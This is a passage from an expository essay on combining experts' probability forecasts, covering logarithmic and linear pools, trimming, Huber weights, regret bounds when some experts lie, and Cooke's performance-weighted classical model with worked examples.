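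It is reasonable for the more precise expert to have more influence when evidence justifies that precision. Pettigrew and Weisberg show this with two people who start from the same prior about a coin's bias and watch different tosses. If one sees k heads in m tosses and the other sees l heads in n, the equal-weight logarithmic pool of their distributions matches the belief of a single observer who started from that prior and saw (k + l)/2 heads in (m + n)/2 tosses. Someone who has watched 1,000 tosses therefore properly outweighs someone who has watched ten. If the two see 70 heads in 100 and 30 heads in 100, the pool is equivalent to seeing 50 in 100. Its centre is right, but it is wider than it should be because the two have seen 200 tosses between them.

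Now suppose both watched only ten tosses. One saw three heads and reports a distribution as wide as ten tosses justify. The other saw seven, but reports the narrow distribution of someone who saw 700 in 1,000. The pool centres on about 70% instead of 50%. Overconfidence has the same effect as invented data, and smaller degrees of it matter too. People's 90% ranges can contain the truth as little as half the time, as the earlier evidence on overconfidence showed. At that rate, if their errors follow a bell curve, their stated standard deviations are about 2.4 times too small. Such an expert influences the pool's centre about six times as much as an equally knowledgeable colleague who reports their uncertainty correctly.

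An expert can dominate the pool without being overconfident. In one example from Carvalho and colleagues, three experts have distributions for a proportion with means of 10%, 50% and 90%. Each standard deviation is a fifth of the mean, so the experts are equally sure in relative terms. Yet the equal-weight logarithmic pool has a mean of 14%, because the first expert's standard deviation is only 2 percentage points and the others' are 10 and 18. If one expert is certain of a single value, the pool puts all its probability on that value, whatever the weights. Carvalho and colleagues note that an analyst can leave out an expert whose distribution is too narrow, if there are outside reasons for doing so.

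### The insider and the long shot

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds do not regard this sensitivity as a fault. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10%, and an insider with privileged information gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%. If the insider had instead said 0.01%, a tenfold change in the better-informed opinion, the arithmetic mean would only fall to 5.005%. The probability given by the geometric mean of the odds would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%.

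This example is persuasive largely because one expert is called an "insider". If we know that one expert is better informed, we can give them more weight under either rule. With a weight of 0.9 on the insider, the linear pool is 1.09%, close to the unweighted geometric figure. At that weight it cannot go below 1%, however low the insider's estimate, because the outsider still contributes a full percentage point. This is a real limitation of the linear pool, which can never fully act on a well-founded estimate near zero.

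An extreme probability does not by itself show that an expert knows more. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of 20 coin flips. One expert thinks the coin is fair and gives every possible sequence a probability of about one in a million. Another gives one particular sequence 10%. The first expert's probability for that sequence is the more extreme, but that expert claims no special knowledge. The geometric mean of the odds gives the sequence a probability of 0.03%, and the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 5%. An opinion should be judged by how far it has moved from a sensible starting point, which is often far from 50%.

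The essay also argues that probabilities, not log-odds, are the right scale for decisions. Suppose you can choose between a certain gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 if some event happens, and two experts put the event's probability at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 by the arithmetic mean and about 5 by the geometric mean of the odds. If the sceptical expert says 0.0000001% instead, the gamble is still worth about 25 by the arithmetic mean. By the geometric mean it is worth about 0.005, and even a prize a thousand times larger would not beat the certain 10. If the sceptic says zero, no prize is large enough. It seems wrong that one person's extreme doubt can cancel a serious expert's 10% chance of a huge gain.

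But expected value is linear in the probability whether we use 5% or 1%, so linearity doesn't settle which is right. The example persuades because we imagine that one of the two experts is right and we can't tell which. Then the arithmetic mean is correct, since the expected value is half of 50 plus half of 0.5.

A lottery example in the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds* favours the geometric mean instead. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, so if the prize were £10 million, a ticket would seem to be worth £100,000. The geometric mean of the odds is about one in 20 million, which makes the ticket worth 51p. Another participant applied the same ten numbers to the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people look at the sequence's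 length and say one in 100 million. The tenth searches a database, finds the sequence in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. Here the arithmetic mean is much closer to the truth, though still too low. Because the ten numbers are the same in both cases, no rule that uses only those numbers can be right in both.

### What an extreme number says about its author

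The disagreement turns on whether a more extreme opinion is more probably a well-informed one. To see what each rule assumes, let q be the probability that the sceptical expert is right, and suppose that otherwise the 10% is right. The best single figure is then q times the sceptic's probability plus (1 − q) times 10%. We can work out which q would make this equal to the geometric mean of the odds:

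| Sceptic's probability | Geometric mean of odds | Implied q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.04% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% | 97% |
| 0.0000001% | 0.001% | 99.99% |

Using the geometric mean in this situation means trusting the sceptic more as the sceptic's opinion becomes more extreme, without limit. The arithmetic mean keeps q at 50% however extreme the opinion is. Neither is a good general policy. A careful specialist's 0.01% usually deserves more than even odds against a casual 10%, but the chance that the specialist has misread the question does not fall to one in 10,000 just because the stated probability is smaller. The economists in the Philadelphia survey who claimed certainty were right only about two times in three.

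Extreme opinions do signal knowledge under some conditions. One participant in the same discussion simulated a probability that starts at 50% and drifts as news arrives, until the event either happens or doesn't. Each expert looks at it once, at a random moment, and reports it accurately. Experts who look later know everything the earlier ones knew and more, and on average their probabilities are further from 50%. Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and the advantage was larger when the news was more dramatic. The result depends on every expert being well calibrated, meaning that events to which they give 10% happen 10% of the time, and no expert in the simulation makes a blunder.

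In another model from that exchange, each expert's log-odds equal the correct log-odds plus random noise. If the correct probability is 1% and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, a typical expert's odds are wrong by a factor of about seven. With very many experts, averaging the log-odds gives a probability close to 1%, but averaging the probabilities gives about 4.4%, because upward errors add far more percentage points than downward errors can remove.

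This advantage depends on having many experts. If a single expert with the same noise says 1%, and we have no other information, the correct probability could be well above or below 1%, and averaging over the possibilities gives about 4.4%. For this reason, the participant who proposed the model withdrew the claim that averaging log-odds was exactly right. The model also assumes bell-shaped noise, under which enormous errors practically never happen. If one expert in fifty types the wrong number of zeros, the average of the log-odds is no longer a good guide.

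If we assume that one expert is right and the others are worthless, the average of their annual probabilities has to be updated over time. Suppose two experts put the annual chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%, which imply expected lifetimes of 10 years and 1,000 years. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected lifetime is 505 years. But applying the arithmetic mean of 5.05% to every year implies about 20 years, because it ignores that survival is evidence against the pessimist. After ten years without failure, the pessimist's weight has dropped from 50% to 26%, and the chance of failure in the following year is 2.7%. Pooling the experts' whole distributions for the lifetime avoids the problem.

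### Bounding and mixing

The simplest repair is to bound the reports before pooling, for example by treating anything below 1% as 1% and anything above 99% as 99%. One expert in five can then change the pooled odds by a factor of at most 6.3, from one bound to the other. On the panel of five:

| Fifth expert | No bounds | 0.1% and 99.9% | 1% and 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 8.5% |
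| 99.99% | 59% | 48% | 37% |

Even the tighter bounds leave a strong pull upwards. They also distort the pooled estimate when the event is rare. Two of the four estimates of the annual probability of nuclear war in the previous section were about 0.4%. Bounding at 1% would raise the pooled figure from 0.84% to 1.33%, although none of the four is an outlier. If all five experts on a panel said 0.01%, the pool would be 1%, a hundred times their unanimous estimate. A sensible bound depends on how often experts who call something practically impossible turn out to be wrong. If that happens once in 500 times, reports below 0.2% add little information.

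The other repair is to mix each opinion with a small uniform component. For a yes-or-no event, a mixture of 2% changes each p to

0.98p + 0.02 × 50%

With a 2% uniform component mixed in, a report of 0% becomes 1%, 0.01% becomes 1.01%, and 10% becomes 10.8%. Unlike bounding, this preserves the order of the experts' reports. The pooled estimate for the panel of five is 8.9%. The 2% can be read as the chance that something went so wrong that the report is uninformative. But 50% is a strange probability to fall back on for a lottery win or a nuclear war, so it would be better to mix in a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. The protection also weakens as the number of outcomes grows. With 1,000 outcomes, a 2% uniform component guarantees each one only 0.002%.

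Mixing also stops a confident expert from taking over a pool of distributions. If we mix each of the bell curves centred on 0 and 10 with 2% of a uniform distribution from −20 to 30, the logarithmic pool has about 55% of its probability around 0, 18% around 10, and the remaining 27% spread thinly across the range. The conflict is visible again. But the narrower opinion, which dominated completely before, now has the smaller share, and the exact split depends on the range chosen for the uniform component.

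Both repairs weaken the veto even when it is right. In the four-state example, mixing 2% of a uniform distribution into each expert's opinion cuts the pool's probability for the true state from 100% to 76%. The repairs can also break external Bayesianity. Suppose the fifth expert gives the cracked seal in the pump a probability of 0.01%, and the failed pressure test raises it to 0.06%. The bound changes both figures to 1%, so the pool loses that expert's share of the evidence. The forecaster can avoid this by bounding or mixing the initial opinions once, pooling them, and updating only the pool. A fixed bound also ignores the other experts' opinions, a limitation that motivates trimming and weights that shrink with distance from the rest of the panel.

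## How can a pooling rule limit the influence of an outlying expert?

A pooling rule can take the rest of the panel into account by sorting the opinions first. The median uses only the middle opinion. A trimmed mean drops the k lowest and k highest opinions and averages the others. A winsorised mean, named after the biostatistician Charles Winsor, replaces the k lowest opinions with the next lowest and the k highest with the next highest, then averages them all.

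The five experts' log-odds are −9.21, −2.20, −1.99, −1.73 and −1.39. With k = 1, the trimmed mean is the average of the middle three, −1.975, or 12.2%. The winsorised mean is the average of −2.20, −2.20, −1.99, −1.73 and −1.73, which is −1.971, also 12.2%. The median is 12%, while the geometric mean of the odds gave 3.5%.

These three results would be the same for any report below 10% from the fifth expert, whether it was 9% or one in a billion. The fifth expert still has some influence, though. Trimming the other four reports on their own gives 13.4%. Adding the fifth report, which is the lowest, keeps the 10% in the average and removes the 20%, so it lowers the result even though the rule discards its value.

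The table also shows what happens if the fifth expert errs in the other direction, and gives each rule's breakdown point as a number of opinions out of five. The next few paragraphs explain the weighting scheme used in the last row.

| Rule, applied to log-odds | Fifth expert says 0.01% | Fifth expert says 99.99% | Bad opinions needed to break it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 59% | 1 |
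| Median | 12.0% | 15.0% | 3 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 12.2% | 15.4% | 2 |
| Winsorised mean, k = 1 | 12.2% | 15.5% | 2 |
| Huber weights, one step | 12.1% | 16.0% | 3 |

A mean that trims or winsorises k opinions at each end breaks down once k + 1 opinions are bad, because at least one of them then gets into the average. Trimming a tenth of a large panel from each end therefore gives a breakdown point of about 10%, compared with nearly 50% for the median.

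The median resists outliers but ignores most of the information in the other opinions, as the online forecasting course notes *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)* point out. If five experts' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the variance of their median is 43% larger than the variance of their mean. The variance of the trimmed mean with k = 1 is about 14% larger, and that of the winsorised mean about 13% larger. A little trimming therefore guards against outliers with only a small loss of precision when there are none, while the median loses rather more. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, recommends trimmed and winsorised means when there is too little past data to estimate better weights.

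### Huber weights

Trimming drops both the highest and lowest opinions even when only one of them is an outlier. On the panel of five, it discards the 20% as well as the 0.01%. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a more selective rule, which gives full weight to opinions near the centre and less weight to those further away.

To apply it, start from the median log-odds, −1.99. The five experts' distances from it are 0.20, 0, 0.26, 0.61 and 7.22. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 0.258. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 0.382, which would estimate the standard deviation if the errors followed a bell curve. Multiplying again by a tuning constant, usually 1.345, gives a threshold of 0.514. Each expert's weight is then

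min(1, 0.514 / distance from the median)

The first three experts are within the threshold and get a weight of 1. The expert who said 20% gets 0.85, and the fifth gets 0.07. The weighted average of the log-odds is −1.979, which corresponds to a probability of 12.1%.

An expert's pull on the result is the weight times the distance. Past the threshold, the pull stays at 0.514 however far away the opinion is. If we keep the same threshold, recompute the weights around the new average and repeat until nothing changes, the result settles at 12.2%, exactly the trimmed mean. This is because the 20% pulls up by 0.514 and the 0.01% pulls down by 0.514, so they cancel and the result depends only on the three middle opinions. In models with heavy-tailed errors, the pull instead fades as an opinion becomes more extreme.

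With a constant of 1.345, bell-shaped errors and a large panel, the pooled estimate has a variance about 5% larger than that of the mean. A smaller constant brings the rule closer to the median and a larger one brings it closer to the mean.

Huber weights can work poorly on small panels because experts tend to give round numbers. If three of five experts say 10%, the median absolute deviation is zero, and so is the threshold. An expert who says 11% then gets as little weight as one who says 0.01%. The forecaster can prevent this by setting a minimum scale in advance.

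### Weights that fall with distance from the other experts

Instead of measuring distance from a centre, a rule can compare the experts with each other. Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, imagine experts who repeatedly revise their opinions after hearing their colleagues'. In each round, every expert moves to a weighted average of all the current opinions, their own included. The weight that expert i gives to expert j is proportional to

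1 / (ε + distance between i's and j's opinions)

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. For a yes-or-no event, the distance is just the difference between the two probabilities.

In their example, three experts give 90%, 5% and 20%, and ε is 0.01. At first the expert who said 90% gives that opinion a weight of 97.5% and the other two only 1.1% and 1.4%, and so moves to 88.1%. The other two experts are closer together and give each other a weight of 5.8%. All three converge on 31.75%, compared with 38.33% for the equal-weight linear pool. They are certain to converge because every weight stays above a fixed positive minimum, so each round shrinks the largest gap between two experts by at least a fixed proportion.

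On the panel of five, again with ε = 0.01, the method gives 11.9%, between the linear pool's 11.4% and the median's 12%. It has little effect because it measures distance in percentage points, and on that scale the 0.01% estimate is hardly an outlier.

Carvalho and Larson tested the consensual pool on 267 American football games from the 2005 season, using forecasts from a contest with 519 entrants. For each game, about 432 people on average gave a probability that a team would win. The consensual pool's favourite won 69.29% of the games and the equal-weight linear pool's won 67.42%, a difference of five games. The average probability given to the losing team was 0.4115 for the consensual pool and 0.4176 for the linear pool. Carvalho and Larson call this second difference highly significant, but forecasters can improve their average score on this measure by exaggerating, since someone who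 thinks a team has a 60% chance does best by saying 100%. The contest used squared probabilities, so honest reports scored best on average. The means and standard deviations in the paper imply average squared errors of 0.202 for the consensual pool and 0.203 for the linear pool, a difference of about 0.2 points a game on the contest's scale, where a perfect forecast scores 100. Discounting distant opinions therefore did no harm to a large crowd's forecasts in this test, but there is little evidence that it improved them.

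Their theoretical justification is also weak. They prove that, under a quadratic score, an expert expects a colleague's report to earn more the closer it is to the expert's own. This shows only that people who believe something expect similar beliefs to do well. The assumption does describe behaviour realistically. After people made their first estimates, Yaniv and Milyavsky showed them two, four or eight other opinions, and found that they heavily discounted those far from their own. People gained a lot from the advice, though less than they could have.

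Another approach measures each expert's divergence from the pool. skfolio, a Python library for building investment portfolios, offers this as an option. It computes the linear pool c, works out each expert's Kullback-Leibler divergence from it, Dᵢ = D(fᵢ‖c), and multiplies the expert's weight by

exp(−α Dᵢ)

before rescaling the weights to sum to one. The default value of α is zero, which means no penalty. On the panel of five, α = 1 raises the linear pool only from 11.4% to 11.6%, and α = 10 raises it to 12.8%.

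The penalty is lopsided because the divergence is weighted by the expert's own probabilities. As an earlier section showed, 0.01% is not far from a pool of 11.4% on this measure. With α = 10, the fifth expert keeps 7.6% of the weight after giving 0.01%, but would keep almost none after giving 99.99%. A forecaster who worries about experts giving probabilities too close to zero should measure the divergence in the other direction or use log-odds.

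An older scheme, from Barlow, Mensing and Smiriga (1986), weights each expert according to how far their opinion is from the one most distant from it. Carvalho and Larson object that one outlying expert can then lower the weights of a majority who agree with each other and are right. In their football test, this scheme picked slightly more winners than the linear pool but had the largest average error of the three methods.

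### When the outlying expert is right

All of these rules treat an opinion's distance from the others as a sign of error. In the earlier case, all five experts start at 15% and only the fifth sees new evidence, which justifies 0.01%. The median, the trimmed mean and the winsorised mean all stay at 15%, so the evidence has no effect on them. The geometric mean of the odds falls to 3.8%. An insurer who charged the expected loss at 15% would charge 1,500 times the right premium.

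A shared bias causes the same problem. In the earlier example, five experts who rely on a faulty report give estimates between 108 and 118 for a quantity whose true value is 100. If a sixth expert measures it independently and says 100, the mean falls from 112 to 110, which is only slightly closer to the true value than the median and the trimmed mean, both 110.5. The sixth expert, the only one who is right, now looks like the outlier. Distance-based weights add another error, because experts who copy from one source agree closely with each other and so receive more weight.

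Robust statistics grew out of problems such as repeated readings from one instrument, where most readings are good and a few are badly wrong. A panel of experts is similar when its members have much the same information and some of them make gross errors, such as misplacing a decimal point. If the experts have different information, the opinion furthest from the rest may be the most informative.

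### Trimming whole distributions

When experts give distributions, trimming changes the width of the pool as well as its centre. The variance of a linear pool is

average of the experts' variances + D

where D, the disagreement, is the average squared distance of the experts' means from the pooled mean. Disagreement therefore widens the pool. But it also goes with a more accurate pooled mean, because for any outcome

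squared error of the pooled mean = average squared error of the experts' means − D

If every expert judges their own uncertainty correctly, so that over many forecasts the average variance equals the average squared error, the pool's variance will exceed its squared error by 2D on average. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves a general version of this result. If two such experts each have a standard deviation of 1 point and their means are typically 1.2 points apart, D is 0.36. The pool then has a standard deviation of 1.17 points but a typical error of only 0.8, so it is nearly 50% wider than it should be.

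Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, propose trimming as the remedy. Exterior trimming drops the distributions with the lowest and highest means and takes the linear pool of the rest. Alternatively, at each possible value of the quantity, the forecaster can drop the experts who give the lowest and highest probability that the quantity falls at or below that value. Both methods reduce D and narrow the pool.

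By contrast, the linear pool is too narrow when experts are overconfident and agree with one another, because their individual variances are too small and their disagreement adds little spread. For such panels, Jose and colleagues suggest interior trimming, which drops the experts in the middle and keeps those on the outside.

Suppose five economists forecast inflation with bell curves that all have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, centred on 1%, 2%, 2.5%, 3% and 6%.

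| Pool | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 2.9% | 1.96 points |
| Exterior trimming (keeps 2%, 2.5% and 3%) | 2.5% | 1.08 points |
| Interior trimming (keeps 1% and 6%) | 3.5% | 2.69 points |

Interior trimming gives outliers more influence. In this example, it raises the weight of the economist who said 6% from one fifth to one half. The word "trimming" can therefore mislead a forecaster who wants to limit the influence of an extreme opinion.

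Jose and colleagues tested the method on the American and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters and found that trimmed pools can beat the linear pool. According to the summary of their results in Taylor and Taylor's *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020), exterior trimming helped with the American survey's inflation forecasts, which were underconfident, while interior trimming helped with its growth forecasts, which were overconfident. A forecaster therefore needs a record of a panel's past forecasts to tell whether it is underconfident or overconfident before choosing how to trim. The direction can also change with the forecast horizon, as it did in Del Negro's analysis of the same survey.

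With enough past data, the best amount of trimming can be estimated. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) pools 90 methods of forecasting large losses on the FTSE 100 and re-estimates the best amount of trimming at each date. It used exterior trimming most of the time, and the best amount of interior trimming was close to zero.

In *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts*, the same three researchers model forecasters who are overconfident and also read too much into past data. In this model, intervals from the average of the forecasts contain the truth too often, and intervals from the median contain it too rarely. The researchers recommend a trimmed average as a compromise. They tested it on random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, and found that trimming significantly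 improved accuracy on several known datasets.

Taylor and Taylor tested several pooling rules on forecasts of total COVID-19 deaths between late April and August 2020. Up to 36 teams forecast the figures for the United States, the 50 states and the District of Columbia, one to four weeks ahead. The rules combined the teams' 95% intervals without using past accuracy. Each pooled interval's score was its width plus a penalty if the true figure fell outside it, so lower scores are better.

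| Average score, in deaths | 22 states with fewest deaths | 25 states in between | 4 worst-hit states and the US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple average | 175 | 948 | 11,872 |
| Median | 85 | 570 | 13,598 |
| Trimming 30% from each end | 88 | 554 | 13,255 |
| Interior trimming, 20% | 183 | 1,056 | 11,123 |

For the first two groups, the median and heavy trimming cut the score by 40% to 50%, a very large gain that suggests a few teams were badly wrong. For the worst-hit places, the simple average beat both, and a little interior trimming did better still. There, the upper ends of the pooled intervals were too low under every rule whose calibration Taylor and Taylor plotted. Most teams erred in the same direction, so the high forecasts that trimming removed were probably among the better ones. This pattern is what a shared bias would produce, but the evidence is weak because the group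 has only five series, one of which is the national total.

The earlier studies that Taylor and Taylor review gave equally mixed results. Park and Budescu (2015) asked volunteers for intervals on general knowledge and economic questions, and found that trimming both ends beat both the average and the median. Gaba and colleagues (2017) found that the ranking of methods for financial and economic forecasts depended on how over- or underconfident the forecasters were. In a forecasting competition with 100,000 data series, the median and interior trimming did best for 95% intervals.

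### Pooling when some experts lie

Guo and Kong give a different kind of support for trimming. They ask which rule does best when an unknown group of experts is dishonest. They measure a rule by its regret, the amount by which its average loss exceeds that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest experts' reports and knows exactly how those experts' evidence relates to the truth. The best rule has the smallest worst-case regret. Worst-case loss would be a poor measure because every rule does badly if the honest experts know nothing.

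Their main model concerns a yes-or-no event, for which each of n experts reports "high" or "low". Honest experts all have the same accuracy, but their errors may be related in any way. Up to k experts lie, knowing the truth and the honest reports. The pooling rule uses only x, the total number of "high" reports.

Guo and Kong first use absolute loss, the distance between the pooled probability and the outcome, which counts as 0 or 1. If the share of liars is small enough, no rule has a smaller worst-case regret than the k-trimmed mean. The trimmed mean drops k reports from each end and gives the event a probability of

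(x − k) / (n − 2k)

or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is above one. If e is an honest expert's chance of being wrong and γ is the share of liars, the regret is

e × (1 − γ) / (1 − 2γ)

If one of five experts lies, the event has a prior probability of 50%, and the honest experts are right 70% of the time, the formula gives a regret of 0.3 × 0.8/0.6, or 0.4.

The first half shows that the trimmed mean's loss is at most 0.4. If the event is going to happen, the liar does most damage by saying "low". The four honest experts say "high" 2.8 times on average, so the pooled probability averages at least (2.8 − 1)/3, or 60%, and the loss is at most 0.4. By symmetry, the same bound holds if the event is not going to happen. The argument uses only the average number of honest "high" reports, so it holds however the experts' errors are related.

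The second half constructs a situation in which no rule can do better:

| | Honest "high" reports | Liar says | Total "high" reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event will happen | 4 (60% of the time) or 1 (40%) | "low" | 4 or 1 |
| Event will not happen | 3 (40% of the time) or 0 (60%) | "high" | 4 or 1 |

Each honest expert is still right 70% of the time. The ideal forecaster, who sees only the honest reports, always knows the answer, because their total is 4 or 1 only if the event will happen and 3 or 0 only if it won't. But the total of all five reports is 4 or 1 in both cases. The event has a 60% chance when that total is 4 and a 40% chance when it is 1, so no forecast based on it can have an average absolute loss below 0.4. The trimmed mean's average loss never exceeds 0.4, so it is optimal.

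On the same panel, the simple average has a worst-case regret of 0.44, so trimming improves the guarantee by less than one might expect. Heavier trimming makes the guarantee worse. Dropping two reports from each end leaves only the median, which is a majority vote when reports are "high" or "low". If the honest experts produce two or four "high" reports when the event will happen, and none or three when it won't, one liar can make the majority wrong half the time, which gives a regret of 0.5. The rule depends on choosing the right k, and Guo and Kong find that the regret grows roughly in line with the error in estimating it.

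Absolute loss is a strange goal for a forecaster, however, because it pushes the pooled forecast to 100% on evidence that justifies only 60%. Guo and Kong regard it as better suited to decisions and prefer squared loss for probabilities. Under squared loss, the best rule is still flat at both ends with a straight line in between, but it is much more cautious. On the panel of five, it gives 40% when one or no experts report "high", 47% when two do, 53% when three do, and 60% when four or five do. Its worst-case regret is 0.24, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

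Even that slight improvement requires knowing the prior and the honest experts' accuracy. If the forecaster knows neither, Guo and Kong prove that no rule beats always saying 50%, with or without liars. If the forecaster knows only the prior, the best rule is to report it.

The share of liars also has to stay below a limit. With a 50% prior and 70% accuracy, the limit is 28.6%, so a panel of five can include one liar but not two. At 90% accuracy, the limit rises to 44%. Above the limit, the best rule under absolute loss ignores the panel and always gives the same answer.

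The theorem's main limitation is that it covers only "high" and "low" reports, where no expert can be more extreme than another. It does not show how to treat a report of 0.01% when the others range from 10% to 20%. When Guo and Kong allow a wider range of reports and of relations between the experts, they find that a small group of liars can attack a rule effectively. The theorem supports trimming in a vote, but it is only an analogy for a panel that reports probabilities.

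In a practical test, Guo and Kong used 100 image classifiers as the experts. Each was trained on 20,000 images and had to decide whether a picture belonged to a certain class. They then added hostile classifiers that always contradicted the majority of the honest ones. The rule designed for squared loss did best, but a majority vote did almost as well, because the classifiers were about 85% accurate and their errors seldom combined in the way the worst case requires. The simple average got much worse as the hostile group grew. But when the added classifiers were few and answered at random, the simple average beat the optimal rule, which was too cautious.

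### Worst-case results for honest experts

The regret approach began with Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust forecast aggregation*, who assumed honest experts with different evidence. They constructed rules with low regret for two experts when either one knows everything the other does and more, or the two have independent evidence of the same kind. For many experts with independent evidence of the same kind, they proved that no rule does appreciably better than always saying 50%, because the right answer depends on the prior. As an earlier section showed, pooling independent evidence means dividing by the prior odds once for every expert but one. When a hundred such experts all say 60%, the event is practically certain if they started from 50% and practically impossible if they started from 70%, so no rule can be accurate in both cases without using the prior.

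Recent papers look for ways around such results. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, give a simple formula for two experts with independent evidence, based on a linear combination of their log-odds. Its regret under squared loss is below 0.0226, and no rule can get below about 0.0225. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, assume only that each expert is calibrated, and show how much a pattern of reports can then reveal. In their example, two weather forecasters only ever say 1/3 or 2/3. Their records together imply that it never rains when both say 1/3, although any average of the two forecasts would be 1/3. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, study estimates of a quantity with a known range, and assume that an expert's information adds no more to a larger panel than to a smaller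 one. The best rule for n experts' medians puts a weight of only 1/n on their average and the rest on the middle of the range. Intervals that claim to contain the truth 80% of the time are no help in the worst case, even with just two experts. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, change what the experts are asked. In one example, every expert adds a private piece of evidence to one that they all share, and no formula applied to their estimates is guaranteed to do appreciably better than the prior. If the forecaster also asks one expert to predict what another will say, the answer reveals the shared piece, which the forecaster can subtract to recover all the private ones.

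## Should an expert's track record set the weight?

A forecaster may give an expert less weight because the expert's opinion is far from the others' or because the expert has been wrong before. Weighting by distance requires no history and can catch a good expert's misplaced decimal point, but it also reduces the weight of an expert who is right when the others are wrong. A track record can help distinguish that expert from an unreliable one, but it won't catch a slip by someone who is usually right.

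Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, use both. In one simple version of their method, the weights wᵢ are the ones that minimise

Σ wᵢ²(xᵢ − m)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)²

where xᵢ is an expert's estimate, m is the centre of the panel and sᵢ is the weight that the expert's past accuracy would justify. The first sum takes weight away from distant opinions, the second pulls the weights back towards the record, and λ sets the balance. The method beat its rivals on forecasts of Walmart's sales and on the Philadelphia survey. It was consistently strong when the two sums mattered about equally, and it tended to rely more on the record as the panel grew.

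### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way of weighting experts by their record is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it to study nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets, where nobody has a long series of past forecasts to score. Instead, they ask the experts typically about ten calibration questions from the same field, choosing questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon know but the experts don't. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) sets out the steps.

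For each question, an expert gives three figures: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These divide the scale into four bins, which should catch the true answers 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these probabilities pₖ, and let sₖ be the share of the N true answers that landed in bin k. The analyst computes

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

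which is 2N times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated chances were right would get a T at least this large by luck. To find it, the analyst compares T with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The information score measures how narrow the expert's distributions are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's figures and the true answer, and extends it by, say, 10% at each end. If bin k takes up a share rₖ of the extended range, the score is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), averaged over the questions.

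An expert's weight is proportional to their combined score, which is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The pooled distribution is the linear pool with these weights. In the "optimised" version, the analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the pool itself the highest combined score on the calibration questions.

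Take two invented experts who answer ten questions, each with a range from 0 to 100, and who give the same three figures every time:

| | Accurate expert | Overconfident expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated 5%, 50% and 95% points | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | 0.19 | 0.016 |
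| Weight without a cut-off | 92% | 8% |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

The overconfident expert is five times as informative, but the accurate expert's calibration score is 59 times as high, so calibration has more effect on the weights, as Cooke intended. On a new question, suppose the accurate expert gives 20, 50 and 80 and the overconfident expert gives 75, 80 and 85. The pool's median is 76 with equal weights and 53 when the accurate expert gets 92% of the weight. Weights based on distance could not have favored either expert, because two experts are always equally far from each other.

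The calibration score depends only on which bin the truth falls in, however near it is to the median. de Nooy (2025), in *Cooke's Classical Model*, gives an example of two experts who answered ten questions almost identically. One expert's median exactly matched the true value four times, but that expert scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83. Exact matches count towards the bin below the median, so that expert had too many true values in that bin.

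### Does it beat equal weights?

Performance weights should do well on the questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that they beat equal weights on those questions in 32 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, ran a fairer test on 49 studies, with 516 experts and 6,508 answers to calibration questions. They set the weights on 80% of each study's questions, scored the pools on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible split, of which a study with ten questions has 45.

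Performance weights had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be about one in five million. The typical ratio between the scores was 1.63. It was 2.1 in studies where the best expert had a calibration score above 0.5 and only 1.2 in the others, so performance weights help most when at least one expert on the panel is well calibrated.

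The advantage of performance weights came from narrower distributions. Equal weights were better calibrated on the held-out questions, with an average calibration score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that earlier comparisons used the same combined score to set the weights and to judge them, on the same questions. Holding questions back avoids reusing the questions, but the score is still reused. Someone who mainly wants ranges that contain the truth could take these figures as favoring equal weights.

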